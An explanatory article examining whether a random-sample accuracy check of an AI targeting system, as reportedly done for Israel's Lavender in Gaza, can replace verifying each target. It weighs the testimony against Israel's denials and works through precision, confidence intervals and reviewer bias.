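# Sample-based accuracy checks in place of verifying each military target

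## How target nominations are made and checked

Targeting, in military usage, means choosing people and objects to attack and matching weapons to them. It begins with a target nomination, a proposal by a person or a system to treat a particular person or object as a target. Analysts used to assemble nominations by hand, but over the past decade several armed forces have adopted AI decision support systems, software that proposes targets or other choices to people, who make the formal decision. These systems can produce nominations faster than analysts can examine them. A military can still examine the evidence about each nominated person or object before attacking, which is individual verification. Or it can use a sample-based accuracy check, reviewing a random sample of the system's nominations to estimate how many of all its nominations are right, and then approve later nominations based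 on that estimate. The best-documented allegation of a military approving nominations this way concerns Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza in 2023. Israel denies the account.

NATO's definition of a target includes areas, structures, objects, people and groups of people, though the United States uses a narrower definition. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a newly disclosed US manual that defines a target by the function it performs for the adversary. The manual gives the example of a front company that ships weapons to a terrorist network. To validate such a target, staff must link its function to the commander's objectives and satisfy the law of war. A nomination therefore rests on a claim of fact (this man belongs to the armed group, this building stores rockets) and on judgements about military value and law. An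 accuracy rate for a targeting system normally measures only how often the claim of fact is correct.

### From data to a strike

Military doctrines divide the targeting process differently. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Militaries reportedly already use AI to nominate and rank targets in the identification phase, and can use it to track and locate them during the mission.

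Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature produced with the AI Now Institute, illustrates the sequence with a single case from an invented war. The story is simplified, but its makers state that advanced militaries use the technology in it. An army is watching a town across the border. Image-analysis software has flagged a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go, and the army logs every phone that enters the site. One phone arrives and sends a text, which translation software renders with the words "launching soon". The duty translator is unavailable. Registration records link the phone to a 30-year-old man named Christo.

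The army's software has already scored the town's residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army, using call records, social media connections and face recognition cameras. Christo has a seven. The system nominates people and objects that score above a set threshold, which here is just below seven, so his score is enough. Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, is a real precedent for this kind of scoring. According to Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, it reportedly processed records from Pakistan's mobile phone network and gave high scores to people whose travel and contacts resembled those of terrorist couriers. They add that such programs were probably only one part of how the US identified targets.

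A human analyst then has three minutes to review the file. It shows that roughly 20% of Christo's Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, that he called its members six times in two weeks, and that cameras tracked him near one of its bases three times. It also includes some social media posts, again in machine translation. The analyst skips the rest and confirms the rating. Command approves the target and sends a drone. The drone's software detects trucks, crates and four figures, which it classes as males of military age based on their size and gait. The analyst recommends a strike before the convoy can leave.

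A sample-based accuracy check would come just after the threshold is applied. The army would list everyone with a score of seven or more, draw some names at random, have analysts spend hours on each, and count how many really belonged to the opposing army. This might happen weeks before Christo's phone reached the community centre, and Christo would probably not be in the sample. Individual verification would come at the three-minute review, when the reviewer examines the evidence about Christo himself. It would come again when the drone finds the trucks, because classing a figure as a man of military age does not identify him as Christo. A sample of scores would not test that identification, the translation of the text, or the link between the phone and its registered owner.

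The equivalent of Christo's file for a building is what the US military calls an electronic target folder. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* gives the example of a folder that sets out the evidence that a building is an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, separately requires attackers to verify their targets.

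Of the real systems, the US military's Maven Smart System has the fullest public description. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone imagery. A user can select the target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. Analysts remain responsible for validating the labels. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers in the exercises that shaped the system also practised filtering out unlawful targets before ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units.

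Blanchard and Bruun point out that a false identification by a decision support system does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, so the safeguard is a user who can challenge the output. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the Middle East, gave the official assurance in March 2026: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted by the Georgetown research centre CSET). Critics do not dispute that a person gives the approval, but Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission that the approval button alone does not demonstrate control. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that Mysyshyn argued the person often lacks the information, time or ability to contest a recommendation. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe the danger as the person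 becoming a "rubber stamp".

### What "90% accurate" can mean

Suppose a system looks for members of an armed group among 100,000 people, of whom 5,000 are members. It nominates 4,444 people, and 4,000 of them are members. Suppose also that someone knows whether each of the 100,000 people is a member, which is rare in war.

| | Belongs to the class | Does not belong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominated | 4,000 | 444 | 4,444 |
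| Not nominated | 1,000 | 94,556 | 95,556 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the screened population that really belongs to the class: 5,000 in 100,000, or 5%. Three other measures describe the system's performance:

- Precision is the share of nominated targets that really belong to the class: 4,000 out of 4,444, or 90%.
- Recall is the share of the class that the system nominates: 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%.
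- The false-positive rate is the share of people outside the class whom the system wrongly nominates: 444 out of 95,000, or about 0.47%.

News reports often use "accuracy" to mean precision, but in statistics it usually means the share of all verdicts that are correct. By that measure the same system scores 98.6%, because it correctly passes over 94,556 people. This score is unimpressive, since a system that nominated nobody would score 95%.

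A commander who hears that a system is "90% accurate" cannot tell from that alone how many of its nominations are wrong. If the figure is precision, one nominated person in ten does not belong to the class. If it is recall, the system finds 4,500 of the 5,000 members, but the commander does not know how many other people it nominates. The figure might also mean that the system is right about 90% of the 95,000 people outside the class, a false-positive rate of 10%, in which case it wrongly nominates 9,500 of them. With recall at 80%, it would also correctly nominate 4,000 members, so its precision would be about 30%.

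A low false-positive rate can mislead in the opposite direction, by making wrong nominations seem negligible. In the table, a rate of 0.47% produces 444 wrong nominations because people outside the class outnumber members by 19 to 1.

All of these figures also depend on the threshold, so an accuracy rate measured at one threshold does not carry over to another. If Christo's watchers lowered theirs to include everyone with a six, the system would nominate everyone it did before, plus others. Recall and the false-positive rate would each rise or stay the same. Precision would usually fall, because people with lower scores are less likely to belong to the class if the scores are at all informative.

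### Checking a system and verifying a target

Precision describes a list of nominations as a whole. The 90% in the table applies equally to the 4,000 people correctly nominated and the 444 wrongly nominated, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A random sample of nominations can be used to estimate how often the system is right, within a margin of error, but that estimate doesn't show whether a particular nomination is right. To check Christo's nomination, someone has to learn who was on the other end of those six calls, have a translator read the text, and ask what else lies on the road past the base.

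The 90% figure is of some use in a single case. A commander who knew only that a man was picked at random from the list could reasonably put the odds that he belonged to the class at nine to one, but would have to give every other name on the list the same odds.

Using the figure anyway is attractive because it saves time. If a proper examination of one nomination takes an analyst two hours, examining all 4,444 would take 8,888 hours, or more than 18 days for 20 analysts working around the clock. The same analysts could examine a sample of 200 in 20 hours. If the sample showed high accuracy, a commander could treat the other 4,244 nominations as good enough, along with whatever the system proposed the following week.

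Analysts are in short supply. An executive of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery, and the US military collects far more than Maxar does. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. That comparison comes from exercises and concerns efficiency, so it doesn't show how many nominations were wrong. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a cell of 20 shared that load equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

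Actual operations have also sped up since then. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. CSIS also says the system can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but gives no error rates to support this. RUSI, a London defence institute, warns in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that even with tight guardrails, the technology may end up driving the decisions when people and machines work at different speeds. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine. According to Amoussou (2026), who relays Bloomberg's reading of internal documents in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, the new version opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets.

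Even before AI, militaries gave some targets more scrutiny than others. Earlier US doctrine let commanders choose which targets to send to the intelligence agencies for vetting, on the ground that vetting every target would strain the agencies. Candidate targets still had to pass validation.

Spot checks are a normal way to test quality. A cartridge factory cannot fire every round it makes, so it fires some from each batch and uses the results to accept or reject the batch. Software teams test samples of output for the same reason, and a military that never sampled its targeting system's nominations would have little idea whether the system worked. Checks also help to repair a system. In the exercises that Probasco describes, soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. The dispute is over whether a good result for the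 system can replace looking at the evidence about the person it has nominated. A factory that accepts a batch knowingly lets a few duds through.

### The available evidence

Outsiders can see little of how this works in practice. Probasco, who interviewed Maven's users and watched an exercise, withholds the system's details because it is in operational use. CSIS drew partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds Maven's software. Nadibaidze and colleagues say they cannot independently verify the accounts they review, including accounts of the stage at which a system was used.

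Most operational records are secret, so the evidence on sample-based checks comes from several other sources. People who say they used such systems have talked to journalists, and armed forces have issued statements and denials. Statistical theory sets limits on what any sample can show. There are also published tests and some field records of other targeting systems. Experiments have examined how people treat a machine's advice once they know its accuracy rate, though many of them were run outside combat. The legal texts are public, but lawyers disagree about what they require of a commander with a long target list and few analysts.

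## The reported sample check of Lavender in Gaza

The allegation that Israel approved targets based on a sample check comes from a single investigation. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported on the system for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its sister publication Local Call. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand involvement with AI-generated targets. He identifies some of them by a single letter and does not identify the rest. The Guardian also covered the story, but its coverage is not a second source because, as Fortune (2024) noted, +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian.

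### Targeting before the check

In Israel's earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, a "human target" was a senior operative whom the army's rules allowed it to kill at home, even with civilians around him. Before such a strike, an officer had to cross-check evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and contact details, and then establish when he was at home, a process known as "incrimination". The list held only a few dozen names, so intelligence staff could do this for each one. The Washington Post describes similar rules for Israel's "target bank", its store of researched targets. Analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate the target.

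On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led militants attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. The army then widened its list of human targets to include every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. In the New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley and colleagues (2024) reported that the army issued the order at 1 p.m. that day and that it let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. But Israel had not routinely tracked Hamas's junior members and did not know who they were. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. told him this was why the army wanted Lavender.

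Researched targets ran out quickly. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force got through much of the target bank within days, and five officers said the army encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of new targets each day. Ben Daniel's (2026) opinion essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* retells a cabinet exchange that the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth published. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told ministers that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

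By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. Lavender cannot account for most of that total, because the army had already credited another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), with helping it bomb 12,000 targets. The Gospel proposes buildings and other objects, while Lavender proposes people.

### How Lavender scored people

Abraham's sources said that Lavender processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers had fed it data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it looked for their characteristics in everyone else. The Washington Post reported that these included membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequent changes of address and phone number, and a mention in Hamas files.

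An Israeli officer described software of this kind in a lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023. The officer, whom Abraham calls "Col. Yoav", headed the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. His slides showed a system that learns the features of known Hamas members and rates other Palestinians by their resemblance to them. He said the army ranked the results and set a threshold. He also said the army had first used the system in its May 2021 operation in Gaza, where it helped identify commanders of missile squads. He stressed that people made the final decisions.

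### The check and the approval

At the start of the war, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks in, around 21 October, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected. They found Lavender 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then gave officers general approval to adopt its lists. Abraham attributes this account to "the sources" without saying how many of the six gave it. B. also cited the 90% figure.

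The figure estimates precision, not recall, because the sample came from people Lavender had already nominated. It is less clear what counted as a correct identification. Abraham says the check tested for affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere he takes the other 10% to be people outside its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, including its police and civil defence workers. If the check counted police officers who were not in the military wing as correct, then more than 10% of the people in the sample were outside that wing.

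The sources said that after the approval, officers had to treat a nomination essentially as an order. They had no duty to ask why Lavender had made it or to look at the intelligence behind it. For junior militants, the only remaining check was whether the target was a man. The military wings have no women in their ranks, so the army assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he had "zero added value" except as a stamp of approval. He said it did not take long to tell a male voice from a female one, and that he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage and did dozens a day.

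This kind of check can detect that a militant has given his phone to his wife, but not that he has given it to his son or brother. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were men bombed in their homes because they were carrying a target's phone.

Other software then tracked the nominated men. One program, which the army called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a man entered his family's house, and the air force would then bomb the house, usually at night. Officers still had to consider how many civilians might die, but no later step rechecked whether the man was a militant. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A strike based on a wrong nomination could therefore kill a civilian and his whole household.

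The sources disagree about the timing. B. recalled that in the first week of the war the limit was 15 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender had nominated, so the army was apparently acting on its nominations before the sample check. Another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and ended mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, the general approval came just as the practice was stopping. A different source said the tracking programs at first included several thousand people, such as members of Hamas's special forces, and the army added everyone on Lavender's list only some weeks later.

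Kingsley's reporting fits the later date better, because the army was still setting new limits on strikes against low-ranking militants on 5 November and again by late January. Nobody has said how many of the people Israel attacked after the check had only a Lavender nomination as evidence against them.

### What changed after the sample

B. told Abraham that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. He said superiors kept demanding more targets and "really shouted at us." At its peak, he said, Lavender nominated 37,000 people, or about 1.6% of Gaza's population. Four of Abraham's sources gave that total. It is not known how many of the nominated people Israel attacked. The total is not an absurd estimate of the armed groups' size, since the Israeli military says that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants, but this does not show that Lavender identified the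 right people.

If the 90% figure applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 were wrongly nominated. The real number was probably higher if the army drew its sample at a stricter threshold, because loosening the threshold usually lowers precision. None of the sources said what the threshold was when the analysts did their check.

B. said that when the army broadened its definition of a Hamas operative, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. He thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them, because they helped Hamas govern but did not really endanger soldiers.

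A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, such as civil defence workers, in the training data. He thought this made Lavender more likely to flag civilians whose communications looked similar. He is the only source for what the training data contained. If the analysts who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have marked any civil defence workers in it as correct, and the 90% accuracy figure would not have reflected those errors.

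Mistaken identity was another source of error. Lavender sometimes nominated militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people whose phone had once belonged to one. One source said that during the war Palestinians changed phones all the time, lost them, or gave them to a friend or a wife. Frequent changes of phone and address also raised a person's score, so civilians may have looked more like militants simply because they fled their homes. Six officers told Kingsley that the military's databases sometimes held outdated information. One of Abraham's sources said that Lavender had nominated some minors.

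### Why some officers defended the method

B. had misgivings about the bombing and thought it would make Israel less safe in the long run, but he defended Lavender. He said it had proved itself and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone in his unit, including him, had lost people on 7 October. He told Abraham that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier.

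Another intelligence officer cited a shortage of time. He said verification was worth an officer's effort for a senior commander but not for a junior militant, and that an army at war had to accept the margin of error and the risk of attacking someone by mistake. A third source said that under the protocol, officers might not know whether Lavender was right about a particular man, but they knew that "statistically it's fine".

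B.'s argument has some force, because grief can distort a soldier's judgement but does not affect how a score is calculated. But the people setting the threshold were grieving too, and by his own account they lowered it when they wanted more targets. He also compares Lavender with an angry soldier, although the procedure it replaced required two independent sources, as well as a senior officer and a lawyer. Nobody has published an error rate for that procedure, so outsiders cannot tell how much accuracy the army gave up. The argument about time is harder to answer on its own terms, since no army could have researched tens of thousands of people individually at that speed. But it does not settle whether Israel needed to attack so many junior militants in their homes. One source, who called them "garbage targets", was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill such an unimportant soldier.

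### Israel's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement to Abraham, their spokesperson denied that the military used AI to incriminate people or had a kill list. The spokesperson said that the military's tools only assisted officers, and that an intelligence analyst had to examine every target independently and verify that it was legitimate.

The Guardian then published a longer IDF statement, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF wrote that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of terrorist organisations. It said the database was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack, and that Israel used no AI system that identified terrorists or tried to predict who was one. It also said its procedures required an individual assessment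 of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target. The IDF "outright" rejected the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The IDF gives its fullest account in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), a web page last updated in October 2026. It says it is "completely false" that Lavender and the Gospel select targets autonomously or that Israel uses them in breach of international law. According to the IDF, a standing procedure for all intelligence officers requires a trained human analyst to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it, after which an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database whose contents it regularly updates and verifies, and says analysts may not treat someone as a lawful target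 only because he appears in it.

The IDF states on the page that the two tools cannot be the sole basis for choosing a target "regardless of how accurate they are". Under that rule, no sample result, whether it showed 90% or 99% accuracy, could replace the analyst's examination. The IDF does not say in any of these statements whether it checked a sample of Lavender's nominations or what it found.

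Much of the denial is about what the rules require, while much of the testimony is about what officers did, so both could be true if some officers broke the rules. The military took roughly this position when the New York Times asked about units that relied on Lavender alone, saying that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did it. But Abraham's sources say the army itself gave the approval, which would be more than rule-breaking by individuals. The written order, if there was one, would show who is right, but neither side has published it.

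The military's claim that it uses no AI to predict who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Col. Yoav described software that rates people by their resemblance to known militants. Three people familiar with Israel's systems told The Washington Post that Lavender itself gives each person a score for how likely he is to belong to a militant group.

### How far later reporting supports the account

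The Washington Post and the New York Times published their investigations in December 2024, using their own sources. Most of those sources are anonymous, so some may be officers who also spoke to Abraham.

| | Abraham | The Washington Post | Kingsley |
|---|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | Six intelligence officers | More than a dozen people familiar with the systems | More than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom helped to vet, approve or strike targets |
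| What Lavender is | A program that rates people from 1 to 100 | A program that gives people a percentage score | A database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses |
| Evidence required beyond Lavender | For junior militants, only that the target was male | One item of human-derived intelligence, cut from two; at times only that the target was male | Different in each unit; in some, none |
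| Sample check and 90% result | Reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Reporting in both newspapers supports the claim that some soldiers relied on Lavender alone. Three officers told Kingsley that in some units, being listed in Lavender was enough for a man to count as a confirmed militant. In other units, officers confirmed a man only after overhearing him discuss his role in Hamas's military wing. One soldier told The Washington Post that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that halving the required work was acceptable in wartime, but that the problem was that officers "sometimes cut all the work". The newspaper also reported that vetting a nomination from Lavender or the Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours.

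Practice seems to have varied a great deal, and the officers who spoke to Abraham may have described its loosest form. A rule that still required one item of human-derived intelligence conflicts with a general approval that required none, unless the rule changed over time or did not reach every unit. Abraham's sources remain the only evidence for the sample, its 90% result and the approval that followed.

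The Washington Post mentions an internal audit of software for processing Arabic, not of Lavender. The audit found that the software was less accurate than a human officer. A former senior official also complained that reports to commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from a human source. A commander who received such reports could not have applied the 90% figure sensibly even if he knew it, because he could not tell which targets it described.

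More testimony appeared in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary about the killing of civilians in Gaza. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers, and that in many cases the intended target was not in the house. They had already used some of the interviews in earlier articles, so not all 24 witnesses are new. One man in the film helped develop Lavender. According to a review by The National (2026), he admits he was "uncomfortable" but says that someone else would have done the job if he had not.

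Other critics have focused on the data and the law. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools Israel was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that found Lavender unlawful. Neither seems to include a new measurement of Lavender's accuracy.

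The death toll cannot be used to calculate Lavender's error rate either. Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, reports that Gaza's health authorities count more than 73,000 Palestinians killed. They do not separate civilians from combatants. Even a complete breakdown would mix people Lavender wrongly nominated with relatives killed beside a real militant and people killed in strikes unrelated to Lavender.

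### What remains unknown about the sample

Anyone trying to judge the 90% figure would need several facts that neither the army nor Abraham's sources have disclosed:

- The exact size of the sample. "Several hundred" could mean 200 or 900, and the margin of error depends on which.
- How the army drew it. The sources call it random, but they do not say from which list, at what threshold, or whether it mixed senior and junior militants. Well-known commanders would have been easy to get right, while the approval mattered most for junior men about whom Israel knew little.
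- Who judged the answers. The checkers were intelligence personnel, but their number, training and independence from the team that built Lavender are unknown. So is whether they saw Lavender's rating before giving their own verdict.
- What they took as ground truth, the answer treated as correct. If they relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes. Nor is it clear what they did with a man whose status they could not establish.
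- Whether the army repeated the check. Abraham refers at one point to internal "checks", in the plural, but he describes only one sample. None of his sources mentions a new one after the army lowered the threshold or broadened the definition of an operative.

The army could also have checked the 90% figure against what it learned after each strike, but it may not have had the records. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. That made it almost impossible to test the model it used to predict civilian deaths. If the military also rarely checked whether the man it had killed was a militant, it had few later results with which to correct the 90% figure.

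## What a random sample of nominations can show

Suppose, for example, that the army drew a random sample of 300 of Lavender's nominations and analysts judged 270 of them correct. The resulting 90% would only be an estimate, even if the army then kept the same threshold and the same definition of an operative, and people in Gaza went on using their phones as before. How close it came to the truth would depend on how many nominations the analysts checked, how they picked them and how well they judged each one.

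### The margin of error

Another 300 names from the same list might have included 262 or 277 correct nominations. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. If they drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula that dates back to the statistician Edwin Wilson in 1927:

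(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share of the sample that reviewers judged correct (0.9), n is the number they checked (300), and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval contains every true precision for which a result like 270 out of 300 would not be unusual. The part before the plus-or-minus sign comes to 0.9064, the part after it to 0.0345, and the divisor to 1.0128, so the interval runs from 86.1% to 92.9%. For the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly nominated, that range implies roughly 2,600 to 5,150 wrong nominations.

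Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which here gives 86.6% to 93.4%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that how often this formula's interval contains the true value varies erratically. With a sample of 100, the 95% interval contains the true value 95.2% of the time if the true proportion is 10.6%, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 10.7%. The paper recommends Wilson's formula for small samples and a close variant for larger ones, where the two give very similar answers.

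The choice of formula hardly affects the example, but it would matter if reviewers judged all 300 nominations correct. The simple formula would then give a range from 100% to 100%, as if the sample left no uncertainty. Wilson's formula would give 98.7% to 100%, which allows for up to about 470 wrong nominations in 37,000.

The real sample of "several hundred" may have been smaller or larger. With the same 90% result, a sample of 200 would give an interval of 85.1% to 93.4%, and a sample of 900 would give 87.9% to 91.8%. To halve the width of the interval, analysts have to check about four times as many names. The length of the full list makes almost no difference as long as it is much longer than the sample, so 300 random names are about as informative about a list of 370,000 as about one of 37,000. Sampling therefore lets a few analysts estimate the accuracy of a system that produces far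 more nominations than they could read.

If the army wanted evidence that Lavender was right at least 90% of the time, though, 270 correct nominations out of 300 would not be enough, because the interval extends well below 90%. The analysts would have needed to find at least 281 correct nominations for the interval's lower end to pass 90%.

### How the analysts pick the names

Wilson's formula assumes a simple random sample, in which names are picked purely by chance and every name on the list is equally likely to be picked. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, describe the ideal method for factory goods as numbering a chip for each item, mixing the chips in a bowl and drawing from it. An army could do the same with a list and a random number generator.

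Analysts short of time might pick the thickest files, because a man with a long record is quicker to judge. But such men are also more likely to be genuine militants. The formula would still produce a range, but it would apply only to well-documented men.

Or they might pick 30 extended families and check ten names in each. One wrongly registered phone could make several names in the same family wrong, so these 300 names would give less information than 300 drawn separately, and the true margin of error would be wider. Wilson's method needs adapting for samples like this, and the Statistics Canada paper *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* covers this.

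Reviewers also have to decide how to count people whose status they cannot establish. Suppose that 30 of the 300 are unclear and that 243 of the other 270 are correct. Leaving out the unclear cases gives a precision of 90%. If all 30 were civilians, the precision in the sample would be 81%, and if all 30 were militants, it would be 91%. The margin of error does not include this uncertainty, so the report should give the number of unclear cases.

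### When reviewers accept wrong nominations

The formula also assumes that reviewers judge every case correctly. Suppose instead that they accept all the right nominations but also a share c of the wrong ones. If the true precision is p, the precision they measure is:

p + (1 − p)c

If the true precision were 80%, a sample of 300 nominations would contain about 240 right ones and 60 wrong ones. Reviewers who accepted half of the wrong ones would count 240 + 30 = 270 as correct and report 90%. Checking 3,000 names would not correct this error, because the 95% confidence interval would narrow to between 88.9% and 91.0% and still exclude the true figure.

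Missing half of the errors would be a poor performance, but it has happened in other kinds of inspection. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that people who inspect products for defects typically make errors 20% to 30% of the time on complex tasks, and miss real defects much more often than they raise false alarms. Studies of one method, which uses a penetrating liquid to reveal surface cracks, have found detection rates of only around 50%.

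Checking an AI system's answers is closer to what Lavender's reviewers reportedly did. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew the right answers. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like mistyped numbers, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the definition of an emission to spot.

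The table applies those miss rates, and a few others, to a check that reports 90%.

| Share of wrong nominations that reviewers accept | True precision | Wrong nominations in 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3,700 |
| 18% (misspelt numbers) | 87.8% | About 4,500 |
| 23% (wrong year or category) | 87.0% | About 4,800 |
| 50% | 80% | 7,400 |
| 69% (misunderstood definition) | 67.7% | About 11,900 |
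| 90% | 0% | 37,000 |

In the last row, reviewers accept nine out of ten wrong nominations, so they would report 90% precision for a system whose nominations were all wrong.

These rates come from online workers reading tables, and trained intelligence analysts may do better. But the analysts' task is harder in one respect, because the right answer is not on the screen. Participants most often missed errors of definition, which have a close equivalent in targeting. One of Abraham's sources called the limit of Hamas membership "a vague boundary". The source asked whether it included someone who drew no salary from Hamas but helped it in various ways, or someone who had left.

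Reviewers who rely on the system's own data are especially likely to accept its mistakes. Suppose Lavender nominates a man because a phone registered to him has called several militants, but his cousin was the one using the phone. A reviewer who opens the call records will find those calls under the man's name and confirm the nomination. To discover the cousin, the reviewer needs evidence that the system did not have, such as a report from someone who knows the family. For errors like this, c is close to one. It should be lower when the data are right but the software has given them too much weight, since a person might weigh them differently.

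Seeing the system's answer first can sway a reviewer even when the reviewer has separate evidence. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had online workers label the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels against each group's answers using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The same labels scored 0.47 against the unaided group's answers and 0.79 against the answers of the group that had seen them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference to how often they adopted them.

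Themes in a conversation are a matter of interpretation, so the effect may be smaller for questions of fact, but expertise does not fully protect against it. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people scored sleep recordings by hand and could revise their work after seeing an AI model's suggestions. The model marked many events that were not there, and the scorers generally could not use its suggestions to improve their results.

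An army could reduce the problem by hiding the system's verdict and mixing nominated people with people the system had passed over, so reviewers could not assume every file was a suspect's. It could also measure c directly by adding files of known civilians. If reviewers accepted 20 of 50 such files, c would be about 0.4, and a measured 90% would imply a true precision of (0.9 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 83%. This test works only if the added files resemble the system's real mistakes.

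Comparing reviewers with one another is also useful. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI research agents, used a second annotator and had the first relabel 20 items without seeing the earlier answers. But agreement does not prove accuracy, because two analysts who read the same faulty phone records can make the same mistake.

Reviewers can also reject right nominations. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, one figure was correct, but only 21% of participants recognised this, which took specialist knowledge. Because right nominations usually outnumber wrong ones, even a low rate of false rejections can greatly affect the measured precision. At a true precision of 90%, reviewers who accepted half of the wrong nominations would still measure 90% if they also rejected about one right nomination in 18. False rejections can therefore make the measured figure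 too low. But when reviewers share the system's data and see its verdict, they are more likely to err by agreeing with it, which makes the figure too high.

### Averages and subgroups

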